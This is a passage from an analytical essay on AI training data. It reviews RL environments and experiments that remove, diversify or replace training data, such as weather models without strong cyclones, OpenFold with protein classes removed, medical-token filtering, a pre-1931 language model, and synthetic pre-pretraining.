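For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Chris Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that build or use these environments. Environments for mathematics and programming came first, and demand has since grown for ones that cover office work, such as filling in spreadsheets, filing reports and using the customer-management program Salesforce. The FAQ also cites a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Some developers build their own. In Making Mind's *Building Reinforcement Learning (RL) Gyms to Shape Agent Learning with Jason Laster* (2026), an engineer at Amazon's AGI Lab described the lab's simulated websites, emphasizing copying every quirk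 of a real page over producing as many pages as possible.

Companies also pay people for examples. Doctors, scientists and other experts write questions and show how they would reason through them. Millidge estimated that Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that supply labelled data, each had annual revenue of around $1 billion in 2025, and believed most of it came from large AI developers.

The spending seems to have produced better models. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reported in January 2026 that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so that 18 months of improvement came from later training alone. If correct, this is good evidence for Morris's fourth stage, because the models improved greatly while the pretraining text stayed the same. But OpenAI was also increasing the computation for reinforcement learning, so a new data source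 and more computing power again arrived together.

It's debatable whether environments are a new data source. The training signal still comes from an automatic check, as it does in mathematics, and only the range of tasks has grown. The idea is also old, as Universe and the Atari collection show. By 2025, though, the learner was a model already trained on web text, which could understand a task and sometimes succeed at it. That gave reinforcement learning some successes to reward.

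Generality depends on how much training in one environment helps in others. If it helps a lot, a few hundred environments might be enough. If it doesn't, developers will have to build one for every kind of work. Sutskever suspected that companies were closer to the second case. In his interview with Patel, he compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and one who does well after 100. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thought current models were like the first. He also suggested that developers choose environments with the public tests in mind, perhaps unintentionally, which would help explain why models score so well on those tests but still make elementary mistakes in use. Millidge drew a similar conclusion from the amount of expert labour involved. He reasoned that if models need specially made examples for each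 skill, they probably still lack something central to learning.

The supply of training data is a constraint whether or not past breakthroughs followed new data sources. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* notes that a typical test for agents has a few dozen to a few hundred handmade tasks, enough to measure a model but far too few to train one. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI will need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect, and concludes that such shortages would slow progress but not stop it.

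### Bets on experience

Silver and Sutton want to go further than simulated offices, with agents that learn continuously over months or years, act in the world through instruments and software as well as conversation, and are rewarded according to measurable results. A health assistant, for example, might learn from a user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep instead of from a rater's opinion of its advice, as current systems do. The user would still choose the goal, and a network would translate it into a suitable mix of measurements.

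This proposal addresses the main weakness of self-play, which is that it needs a simulator and a definite score. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the older agents never moved from closed problems to open-ended ones, but they think agents can do so now because language models can already operate computers and reason about unfamiliar tasks. However, real trials take far longer than simulated games, and Silver and Sutton themselves suggest that this delay may slow such systems' improvement.

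Silver is now pursuing the idea at Ineffable Intelligence, and Sutton at Oak Lab. In 2025 Sutton presented a design called OaK ("options and knowledge") for an agent that starts with no built-in knowledge of its surroundings. The agent would pick out features of its experience, set itself the goal of bringing each one about, learn a skill for doing so, and plan by predicting where each skill leads. Sutton said the design depends on networks that can keep learning indefinitely without losing what they have learned. Current methods do not reliably provide this, so his approach depends on a new algorithm as well as a new data source.

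Founding a company is evidence of what its founders believe, but either venture would support the claim about sources only if it produced a system that learned mostly from experience and became good at several unrelated kinds of work. AlphaProof doesn't meet that description, since it began with human proofs and only does mathematics.

In a survey for a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The survey had 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics, and took place before most of the spending on environments. The question also did not distinguish between reasons for doubt. Silver could answer "unlikely" because he thinks human text is the wrong source, while Sutskever could give the same answer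 because he thinks the models generalise too poorly from any source.

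## Experiments that take training data away

Unlike the historical record, an experiment can separate the effects of data from those of computing power. Researchers train two models with the same design and amount of computation, one on a full dataset and the other on a version with something specific removed, such as every mention of a subject. Then they test both models on the removed material and on everything else. If the second model lacks an ability that the first has, it needed the removed data to acquire it, but the remaining data must have been enough for any ability that both models have.

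A model might also do worse simply because it has less data. A careful experiment therefore includes a control model, whose dataset is just as small but has lost examples at random:

effect of the missing kind = score after random removal − score after targeted removal

Suppose the full model scores 80, the control 78 and the model trained without the targeted data 50. Having less data lowered the score by 2 points, and lacking that particular kind of data lowered it by another 28.

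### Weather without strong cyclones

The best-controlled example comes from weather forecasting. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can forecast the strongest storms when its training data includes only weak ones. The model is FourCastNet, a network that, like GraphCast, learns from the ERA5 weather record to predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead.

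Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. The researchers deleted every moment between 1979 and 2015 when sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly corresponds to a storm of Category 3 or above. This removed a quarter of the record. For the control dataset, they deleted a random quarter with the same seasonal spread but kept all the strong storms. They trained a model on each dataset five times, starting from different random weights, and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

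The full model and the control did about equally well, although both somewhat underestimated the storms' strength. The model trained without strong storms failed to forecast them. When Hurricane Lee formed in 2023, its winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. Almost all the forecasts from the full model and the control had Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, the level of a Category 5 storm. The model trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. Even when a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in its training data, this model predicted that the pressure would return toward the range in that data. Such errors are dangerous because the output looks like a normal forecast of a moderate storm.

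The same model still matched the others on everyday weather worldwide, on Category 1 and 2 storms, and on the Category 5 storms' paths, which depend mostly on the surrounding winds.

Sun and colleagues also trained versions on data that lacked strong storms from only one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These versions did much better, predicting that storms in the missing region would strengthen, often to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as the full model's. The researchers found this surprising because the input implicitly includes a storm's location, so the network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

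Storms outside the tropics helped much less. The researchers had left them in every training set, and many of them also have pressures below 988 hPa. But they get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. The model evidently needed examples of the same physical process, rather than just equally low pressures.

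A further check suggests that even the full model had not learned all the relevant physics. In a real cyclone, above the layer of air nearest the surface, the pull of low pressure approximately balances the forces on the circling wind:

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f·V

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. Category 5 storms in ERA5 satisfy this equation, but FourCastNet's forecasts violated it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, whether or not the model's training data included strong storms.

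The experiment covered one network and one kind of extreme weather. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examined three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones. Two models in operational use improved on the forecasts of a leading physics-based system, and the improvement was larger near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. The study did not remove any training data, so it cannot show whether the newer models need examples of strong storms.

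### Proteins with whole classes missing

AlphaFold 2's network was far less affected by missing training data. DeepMind had published the program without the code for training it, so Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues rebuilt it and trained it from scratch in *OpenFold* (2024). Their version reached about 90% of its final accuracy in the first 3% of training time, so they could repeat the early part of training on many reduced datasets. They left out the extra training on the network's own predictions, because those predictions would have carried information from the full archive into the reduced sets.

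Each prediction received a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the distances between parts of the protein matched the measured ones. The network peaked at 0.83 when trained on all of the roughly 132,000 protein chains, and passed 0.81 with 10,000 chosen at random. With only 1,000, it still reached 0.64, slightly above the first AlphaFold's median of 0.62 in a 2018 competition, although that program had trained on more than 100,000 chains. The two programs were tested on different proteins, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the new design made up for having about a hundredth of the data.

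A random sample of proteins still contains most kinds, so Ahdritz and colleagues used CATH to remove whole kinds. CATH is a catalogue that sorts sections of proteins at several levels of detail. The broadest level, class, depends on whether a section consists mainly of helices, mainly of flat sheets, or of both. The next two levels are 42 architectures, which describe how these pieces are arranged overall, and 1,385 topologies, which also take account of how the pieces connect. The researchers set some categories aside for testing, then trained networks on smaller and smaller shares of the rest. The table shows the networks' scores on a common set of recent proteins.

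| Share of available categories kept | Selected by topology | Selected by architecture |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.806 | 0.795 |
| 50% | 0.786 | 0.763 |
| 10% | 0.678 | 0.627 |
| 5% | 0.567 | 0.586 |

Removing half the categories reduced performance only slightly, but removing more reduced it substantially. Variety mattered more than quantity, since a network trained on about 6,400 chains from a tenth of the topologies did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains picked at random.

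The most severe test removed nearly all sheets or nearly all helices from the training data. Networks trained this way still scored above 0.7 on proteins that contain both. Given a protein made almost entirely of sheets, the network trained on helices failed to form the sheets properly and added a small helix where none belonged. The network trained on sheets made the opposite mistake on a protein made of helices. Neither prediction was a complete failure, however, and where the helix-trained network failed to form true sheets, the chain still followed roughly the right path. Ahdritz and colleagues concluded that the network learns mostly from short local patterns, which recur in proteins with very different overall shapes.

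There are two reasons to be cautious about this success. Proteins classed as mainly helical contain a few sheets, and those classed as mainly sheet contain a few helices, so neither kind of structure was completely absent from the training data. More importantly, the researchers removed measured structures but kept the related sequences, which carry some information about a protein's shape whatever its class. FourCastNet had no such second source of information about strong cyclones.

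The network also does poorly when the missing shape is very different from the known one. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes an experiment by Bryant and Noé, who retrained AlphaFold 2's network on a dataset that excluded the alternative shapes of proteins with more than one shape. The retrained network predicted 57% of the missing shapes, mostly those that involved small or moderate movements. It had trouble with large changes and consistently failed on proteins that refold completely, as RfaH does.

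### Text without medicine

Researchers can also remove a subject from a language model's training text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, did so as a safety measure, hoping to produce models that never learn dangerous skills. They used medicine as a stand-in for those skills because their models were too small to show any dangerous ability. They wanted the models to lack medical knowledge but keep everything else, including biology.

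Deleting every document about medicine would leave many medical passages in other documents, and these can be enough to learn from. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English pages, a few of which quoted French, and the model learned basic French. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They trained a small network to judge from context whether each token was medical, since "virus" might refer to an infection or a computer program. In one version of the experiment, the language model could read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In another, a blank marker replaced them.

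To measure the effect, the researchers asked how much computation an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally badly:

slowdown = computation used on filtered text / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

For the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, replacing medical tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. This means it predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents caused a slowdown of only about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size, so more computation did not make up for the missing text over the range tested.

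The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked about health in ordinary language, they gave mostly wrong and sometimes incoherent answers, including that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". They did slightly worse in biology, which is close to medicine and shares much of its vocabulary. The researchers saw no loss in other sciences or in the humanities. A stricter filter would have done more damage to other subjects, because it removes more non-medical text.

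The filtered models could still tell medical tokens from others, which might seem to require medical knowledge. A simple classifier that used their internal activity identified medical tokens almost as well as one that used an unfiltered model's. After a little extra training, models in which the blank marker had replaced medical tokens declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without declining more questions about other subjects. But the filtered models were poor at separating neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models were distinguishing familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which would not require medical knowledge.

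The near-chance exam scores are not very surprising, because much of medicine consists of facts, such as which drug treats which disease, that nobody could work out from general reading. This fits Ruis and colleagues' finding that answers to factual questions depend on particular documents, but it is weaker evidence about whether reasoning also depends on documents about its subject. Rathi and Radford also warn that much larger models might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses, or from examples in a prompt.

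### Text that ends in 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, removed far more than medical text by training a language model only on English text from before 1931. The model, talkie, has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. The cutoff date is practical, since works published by the end of 1930 are out of copyright in the United States.

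For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. This is closer to swapping data than removing it, because the twin gained modern subjects but lost most of talkie's old newspapers and patents. Both models learned from human-written text, so the experiment varies the period and subject matter but not the broad source.

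The twin did better on average. The gap was widest on tests of knowledge, many of which include questions about things that did not exist in 1930. Dropping those questions roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on core tests of language understanding and numeracy. A model apparently does not need the web to learn grammar or simple arithmetic, which people wrote about just as clearly a century ago.

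In a more demanding test, the researchers asked talkie to write computer programs. Nothing written before 1931 describes a programming language, so they put a few sample Python functions in the prompt and asked for new ones. They gave each model 100 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt worked. This rule is generous, because a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

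Even so, models trained on old text solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, which contains a great deal of code. The models trained on old text improved slowly with more computation, and every correct answer they gave was either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a slight change to an example in the prompt. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoder by copying the function and changing a plus sign to a minus.

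Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, because "decode" is an old word and talkie's training data could have included text about ciphers. But with 100 attempts, a model that copies an example and makes small random changes could also make the right change by chance. Counting how often talkie tried the minus sign, compared with other single-character changes, would help distinguish these explanations.

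#### Bad scans and leaks

The software that turns scanned pages of old books into text makes many mistakes. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues trained models on the same old works in different transcriptions. Models learned only 30% as efficiently from raw machine transcriptions as from text transcribed by hand, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. So part of talkie's disadvantage probably comes from transcription errors rather than from what the writers of old texts did not know. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts, which the training data is meant to exclude.

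Leaks have the opposite effect because they give the model information it should not have. A smaller version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The 13-billion-weight version has picked up some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Misdated library records and modern introductions to old books can cause these leaks. The chat version has even more modern influence because its developers used Anthropic's Claude models to grade its answers and generate practice conversations, but the comparison with the twin used the base models.

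Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured the leaks independently. They asked several historical models about 1,744 events from 1700 onwards. By a lenient standard, Talkie's chat version correctly described 53.3% of the events before its cutoff but only 0.9% of the later ones, about nine events. Some later knowledge had leaked, but not much. The researchers traced two leaks in their own model, TypewriterLM, to journals that the library had filed under the year of their first issue. One series began before 1913, so a later volume that mentioned the Civil Rights Act of 1964 entered the training data.

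Luo and colleagues also found a problem with the tests. In HellaSwag, a common test of language models, the model picks which of several endings best continues a description of an everyday activity. They kept only questions on timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing, then had an AI model rewrite some of them in older prose, for example by turning cookies into biscuits baked at the hearth.

| Model | Timeless subjects, modern wording | Timeless subjects, older wording |
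|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL (modern) | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Talkie | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 32.3% | 36.0% |

Qwen3-4B's lead over talkie fell from 15 points to less than 2. The rewriting may have made some questions harder or less clear, but this does not easily explain why TypewriterLM and GPT-1900 improved. Some of what looks like missing common sense in a historical model is therefore unfamiliarity with modern English. Talkie's twin would presumably also have lost some of its advantage on the rewritten questions.

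Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. In June, the project's Hugging Face page, talkie-lm, still listed only models with 13 billion weights. The researchers estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Testing a larger model would show whether programming ability improves with scale or stays at the level of copied examples.

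### Could a model from 1911 discover relativity?

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test of the same kind, which is whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would be strong evidence that a model can go beyond its data, because nobody in 1911 had the complete theory for the model to copy.

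The choice of date matters a great deal because much of the groundwork for general relativity existed by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity and had argued that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, and mathematicians had developed the geometry Einstein would need. Combining and extending this work would still be a remarkable feat for a model. Much of the work was in German, French or Italian, so an English-only collection like talkie's would lack many of these sources.

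Michael Hla used an earlier cutoff, training GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion weights, on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. According to his model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, he next trained it on physics texts, then on example answers, and finally with reinforcement learning that rewarded reasoning about physics. The prompts presented observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, including the photoelectric effect (in which light knocks electrons out of a metal), the radiation of hot objects, and radioactive decay. The model had to explain why its physics failed.

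The card reports a score of 0.58 for this version and a better result for a later one. It does not explain the scale or give a score for a similar model trained on modern text, so the number is hard to interpret. The task was also easier than the one physicists faced. Hla could choose observations that had turned out to be decisive, whereas a physicist in 1900 had to work out which of many puzzles mattered. Rewards for good reasoning can also introduce hindsight if they favour answers that resemble later physics.

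A poor result would be just as hard to interpret, because the model is so small and was trained on so little text. Luo and colleagues gave the base version of GPT-1900 multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. It answered 36.7% of the easier set correctly and 23.9% of the harder set, where guessing would score about 25%. GPT-2 XL, a modern model with half as many weights, scored 50.8% and 28.2%. If a model cannot reliably answer school questions, its failure to discover quantum theory does not show whether the old text contained enough clues.

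A convincing test would need a model so capable that an otherwise identical one trained on modern text could do advanced physics. The shortage of old text makes this difficult, since even a trillion tokens is a small fraction of what developers now use. Leaks of modern text would also matter far more than they did for talkie. If the training data included even a few pages about relativity, the model could recall the theory instead of discovering it, and a larger model would be better at using those pages.

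### What could replace the missing data

The networks lost abilities for which the remaining data offered no close substitute: medical knowledge, facts about the world after 1930, most programming, and predicting that a tropical cyclone would strengthen beyond Category 2. Abilities survived when other examples showed the same pattern. Training on strong storms in one ocean helped FourCastNet with storms in another, short stretches of protein chain helped OpenFold with unfamiliar proteins, and talkie learned ordinary English from old newspapers. So the networks did more than look up the most similar case, but they did not go far beyond the processes and patterns they had seen.

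This supports the ceiling claim for the networks tested, though a better design can reduce the effect of missing data, as AlphaFold 2's did. It does not show that the remaining data lacked the necessary information. Physics-based weather models can produce a Category 5 storm without examples of one because they calculate how air and water behave from general equations. Scientists used many other measurements to find those equations, so the weather record alone might not have been enough. But FourCastNet's training data contained thousands of weaker storms governed by the same laws, and a model that learned those laws might have forecast the stronger ones.

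## Experiments that widen or replace the training data

Talkie and its modern twin learned from different text, but people wrote all of it. Other experiments make the training data more varied without using more computation, or begin training with data that no person produced.

### How many tasks it takes to learn a method

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied variety in a setting simple enough to control completely. They trained small transformers on regression problems. Each task is a hidden list of eight coefficients, w. The model sees up to 16 examples, each with a random input x (also eight numbers) and an output

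y = w · x + noise

The model has to predict each output from the examples before it. It must work out the task from the prompt without changing its weights, as GPT-3 does with its translation examples. Researchers call this in-context learning.

The training data contained a fixed number of tasks, each with a fresh supply of inputs. A model could do well in training by memorising every list of coefficients and checking which ones fit the examples. It could also learn ridge regression, a standard formula that works for any list. With only one coefficient, the two methods estimate it as follows:

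memorised tasks: Σᵢ wᵢ · e^(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σᵢ e^(−Eᵢ/2σ²)

ridge regression: Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

Eᵢ is the total squared error that memorised task i makes on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25.

Suppose a model has memorised the coefficients 1 and 3, and the true coefficient of a new task is 2.4. The examples are x = 1, 2 and 3 with y = 2.4, 4.8 and 7.2. The first method puts almost all its weight on 3, the closer coefficient, and predicts 12 for x = 4. Ridge regression estimates a coefficient of 2.36 and predicts 9.4, close to the correct answer of 9.6. More examples of the new task would not help the first method, because 2.4 is not one of the memorised coefficients.

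With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the first method and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they behaved more like ridge regression. The change was clearest when Raventós and colleagues trained the models on more sequences from the same tasks. Below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra sequences could push a model towards memorisation and make it worse at new tasks. Above the threshold, they brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though memorising the tasks would have given a lower training loss.

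So more data helped with new tasks only if the data were varied enough. The threshold was low compared with the number of possible tasks. It roughly doubled when the number of coefficients doubled from 8 to 16, and again from 16 to 32, whereas the number of tasks a model would have to memorise to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially with the number of coefficients.

The threshold also depended on the network. A smaller transformer started to generalise when trained on between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered the threshold but somewhat reduced accuracy. The same tasks can therefore lead one network to memorise and another to learn a general method, a difference that the source of the data alone cannot explain.

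### Tasks of a different form

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) got a less encouraging result from a similar experiment. They trained transformers on mixtures of function families, such as straight lines and waves, and drew a new function for every training sequence. Given a few points, a model trained on a mixture could identify which family they came from and predict further points about as well as a model trained on that family alone.

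The model failed on functions that belonged to neither family. When the points came from a line and a wave added together, its predictions were reasonable if one of the two dominated and erratic otherwise. It coped with waves of somewhat rare frequencies but broke down at extreme ones, which made up only about 100 of its billion training examples. Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data cover than on any built-in tendency to generalise.

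The two experiments probably differ because they tested different kinds of novelty. Raventós and colleagues drew their new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, and one formula solves them all. With enough tasks, training favoured that formula over memorising. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained on lines and waves, then tested sums of the two. Predicting a sum takes a method that neither lines nor waves require, so the model could fit an unlimited supply of both without learning it. Training on a few sums might have changed this, but they did not try it.

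Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied the number of training tasks and their range separately. Each task was defined by ten coefficients, treated as a direction in ten-dimensional space, or a point on a sphere. Training tasks came only from a cap around one pole, while test tasks could come from anywhere on the sphere. When the cap extended less than about 120° from the pole, models did well inside it and worse outside. When it extended further, they did equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole, where they had seen no examples. A model could see enough tasks to handle new ones inside the cap and still fail outside it, so the range of tasks mattered separately from their number.

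A 120° cap covers about 94% of the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere, so the models had seen nearly every direction and were extrapolating less than it seems. The results for smaller caps are in a way more impressive. Models trained on a 45° cap, which covers less than 1% of the surface, did better at the far pole than the best possible method that assumes every task lies within the cap. They were far from accurate there, but they had learned something that applied beyond their training tasks. However, every task followed a linear rule, and the networks were tiny.

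### More varied photographs

Image recognition offers a test with real data. Fang and colleagues had traced the robustness of CLIP, a family of image-recognition models, to the variety of its training images. But in their ImageNet comparison, neither captions nor labels produced an especially robust model, so they also tried to reproduce CLIP's robustness with as little language as possible.

The researchers used about 15 million captioned images from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They trained one model on the images and captions with the standard CLIP method. A second model first learned from the images alone, by matching altered copies of the same picture. To teach it the names of objects, the researchers searched the captions for ImageNet categories, which gave labels for 11% of the images, and then discarded the text. The second model recognised 35.7% of standard ImageNet pictures, compared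 with 37.9% for the CLIP model, and was about as robust.

Fang and colleagues also tested the wording that CLIP uses to name categories, such as "a photo of a dog". In more than 100 trials, some wordings raised the robustness score, but only by lowering accuracy on ordinary images, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. To test the training objective, they trained models on ImageNet using several other methods with objectives like CLIP's. These models gained little or no robustness.

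The models were much less accurate than the original CLIP, so the result might not hold for models as accurate as CLIP. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes this limitation and still describes the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question. Much of ImageNet also came from Flickr, so the two collections differ in how people selected the images rather than in the kind of source.

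### Forecasting with one source or twenty

A more direct test combines measurements from unrelated fields. In *A foundation model of numerical intelligence with cross-disciplinary generalization*, Wu, Yu and Yang (2026) trained a forecasting model called UNICON on 20 sources, including river flows, road traffic, electricity grids, ocean conditions and subway ridership. UNICON represents each system as a network of points, such as river basins or traffic sensors, with measurements that change over time. Its prompt contains several examples of past measurements and what followed them, then a new set of measurements to continue. As in the regression experiments, the model must infer the pattern from the examples, without any change to its weights.

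Wu and colleagues tested the effect of variety by training models of the same design and size, with the same total computation, on 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 sources. Models trained on one source did well on that source and poorly elsewhere. Adding sources improved forecasts for systems outside the training data, including three from fields that no training source covered: air quality, disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, and visits to Wikipedia's mathematics pages.

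The added variety reduced accuracy on the original sources surprisingly little. With 20 sources, each received only about a twentieth of the training. On each of the two sources compared, one of traffic and one of rivers, the 20-source model did much better than a model trained on that source alone for about a twentieth as long, and nearly as well as one trained on it alone for the full time. Much of what the 20-source model learned from the other 19 sources must therefore have transferred to traffic and rivers.

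On the Wikipedia pages, UNICON matched a leading system trained specifically for them. On the other new fields, it beat a simpler method that averages the outcomes of the most similar past measurements, but did worse than systems trained specifically for those fields. UNICON's errors increased when the researchers removed the examples it was given, altered their numbers or paired past measurements with the wrong outcomes.

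A field absent from the training data can still contain patterns the model learned from other fields. Subway ridership and visits to mathematics pages probably both follow the working week, so the Wikipedia result may depend partly on a few related sources rather than on variety in general. Repeating the experiment without the sources that follow people's routines would help settle this. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they compared particular combinations of sources, so their results do not give a general rule for how performance improves as more are added. The comparison also held computation constant but not the amount of distinct data, so a model trained on one source may have reused its data more often.

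UNICON weakens the idea that training on measurements produces only narrow systems. Unlike AlphaFold or GraphCast, it handles many fields, and it did not learn from any text. Its training resembles that of DeepMind's agents in generated game worlds, except that it used data from real systems instead of a single simulator. But every task was a numerical forecast in the same format, which its designers had to create, and its abilities are still far narrower than a language model's.

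### Training that starts without human data

Language models learn from the patterns in text as well as from its meaning. If their reasoning ability comes from the patterns, data with similar patterns but no meaning might teach some of the same skills. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* by training models on moving patterns of coloured squares before training them on text.

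A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update together at each step by the same rule. Each cell's next state depends on its current state and its neighbours'. Lee and colleagues used grids of 12 by 12 cells with ten possible states, and took the rule from a small neural network with random weights. They turned each run into a sequence of tokens, one for every block of four cells, and trained a transformer to predict the next token. Every sequence followed a new rule, so the transformer had to infer the rule from the earlier grids. This resembles the regression experiments, with an almost endless supply of tasks.

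The researchers then replaced the transformer's vocabulary and trained it on ordinary text. They measured the result by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. In their largest experiment, a model with 3 billion weights trained on 98 billion tokens of web text. Training it first on 164 million tokens of automata, less than 0.2% as much data, lowered its final perplexity by about 6%, equivalent to a fall of about 0.06 in the loss. The effect on reasoning was mixed in a model with 1.6 billion weights. It solved 37.9% of the problems in a test of school mathematics when allowed 32 attempts at each, up from 36.6%, but did not improve significantly at programming.

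Training first on automata worked better than training first on ten times as many tokens of ordinary text. Lee and colleagues suggest that early training on text teaches mostly shallow patterns, such as which words often appear together, while automata require a model to find a hidden rule. Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that relate each token to earlier ones.

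Other experiments have used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules. One popular formal language uses many types of brackets and requires every bracket that opens to eventually close. *Procedural Pretraining* used simple algorithms. Training a model first to sort lists helped it with ordinary language but not with code, while training it first to remove duplicates helped with both.

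Random programs are a more general source. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) studies data made by feeding random noise into a randomly chosen program, then repeatedly feeding the output into another. Under certain conditions, each round brings the data closer to a theoretical mixture of everything that programs can produce, in which outputs of short programs are the most common. A learner trained on this mixture would meet every pattern a computer could generate. However, repeating the process does not always lead to the full mixture, and no real network could learn all of it. The paper also reports experiments in which training on the output of random neural networks made later learning faster.

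#### Whether the benefit lasts

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues tested larger models in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (September 2026). The models had 500 million to 7 billion weights and trained on up to 100 billion tokens of text. Most trained for 500 steps on bracket strings and then for at least 10,000 steps on text. The team trained models of three sizes on four mixtures of web pages, code, mathematics and other writing. In 9 of the 12 combinations, the bracket training raised the average score on ten tests by at least 0.6 percentage points. At 3 billion weights, it reduced the text needed by at least 21 billion tokens.

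Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the useful kinds of artificial data improved a model's ability to retrieve information from much earlier in a text. They found no consistent link between the gains and the model's sense of grammar, although earlier researchers had thought that the nested brackets prepared a model for grammar. Including 13 times as much mathematics in the later training made no difference to the benefit, but removing web pages nearly eliminated it, so the bracket strings did not work as a substitute for ordinary text.

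A month later, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, questioned whether artificial data were worth using. They repeated the automata experiment and at first found a similar benefit, a 5.4% fall in perplexity. Then they greatly reduced the random values that represent each token at the start of training. This improved both models, but the one trained only on text improved more and caught up. Lee and colleagues had not tried this change, though they had checked whether better starting weights could explain their results and found that the model trained on automata had still done better.

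Stern and colleagues also compared models trained with the same total computation, so training on artificial data left less computation for text. Including artificial data never gave a lower loss on text than training only on text, even in a model with 881 million weights trained on 50 billion tokens. When only 100 million tokens of text were available, training on them repeatedly was better than using part of the computation for automata or brackets. Models also lost what they had learned from the artificial data once training on text began. Mixing the two throughout training prevented this loss of learning but did not significantly improve the models' language.

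Artificial data helped as extra training when text was very scarce. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, which may be comparable to the amount of language a person learns from, models trained first on automata or brackets did better. With a billion tokens, the advantage disappeared.

These results conflict with those of Yamaguchi and colleagues, who found benefits after far more text. One reason may be that they did not vary the starting values, so their ordinary models may have been weaker than necessary. They also ran a control that spent the first 500 steps on text instead of brackets, and it gained almost nothing. But between the two phases they reset the optimiser, the part of the training program that uses past updates to guide the next ones. Stern and colleagues found that such a reset harms a model that continues with text. They avoided it in their own control and suggest that others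 do the same. Rerunning the larger models with better starting values and no reset for the control would show how much of the benefit remains.

All these experiments trained models on artificial data either before human text or alongside it. None produced a broadly capable language model from automata, brackets or random programs alone. At best, the models learned skills from the artificial data that they could also have learned from human text, such as finding a rule or retrieving an earlier item, and perhaps learned them more efficiently.

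### Whether different sources lead to the same picture of the world

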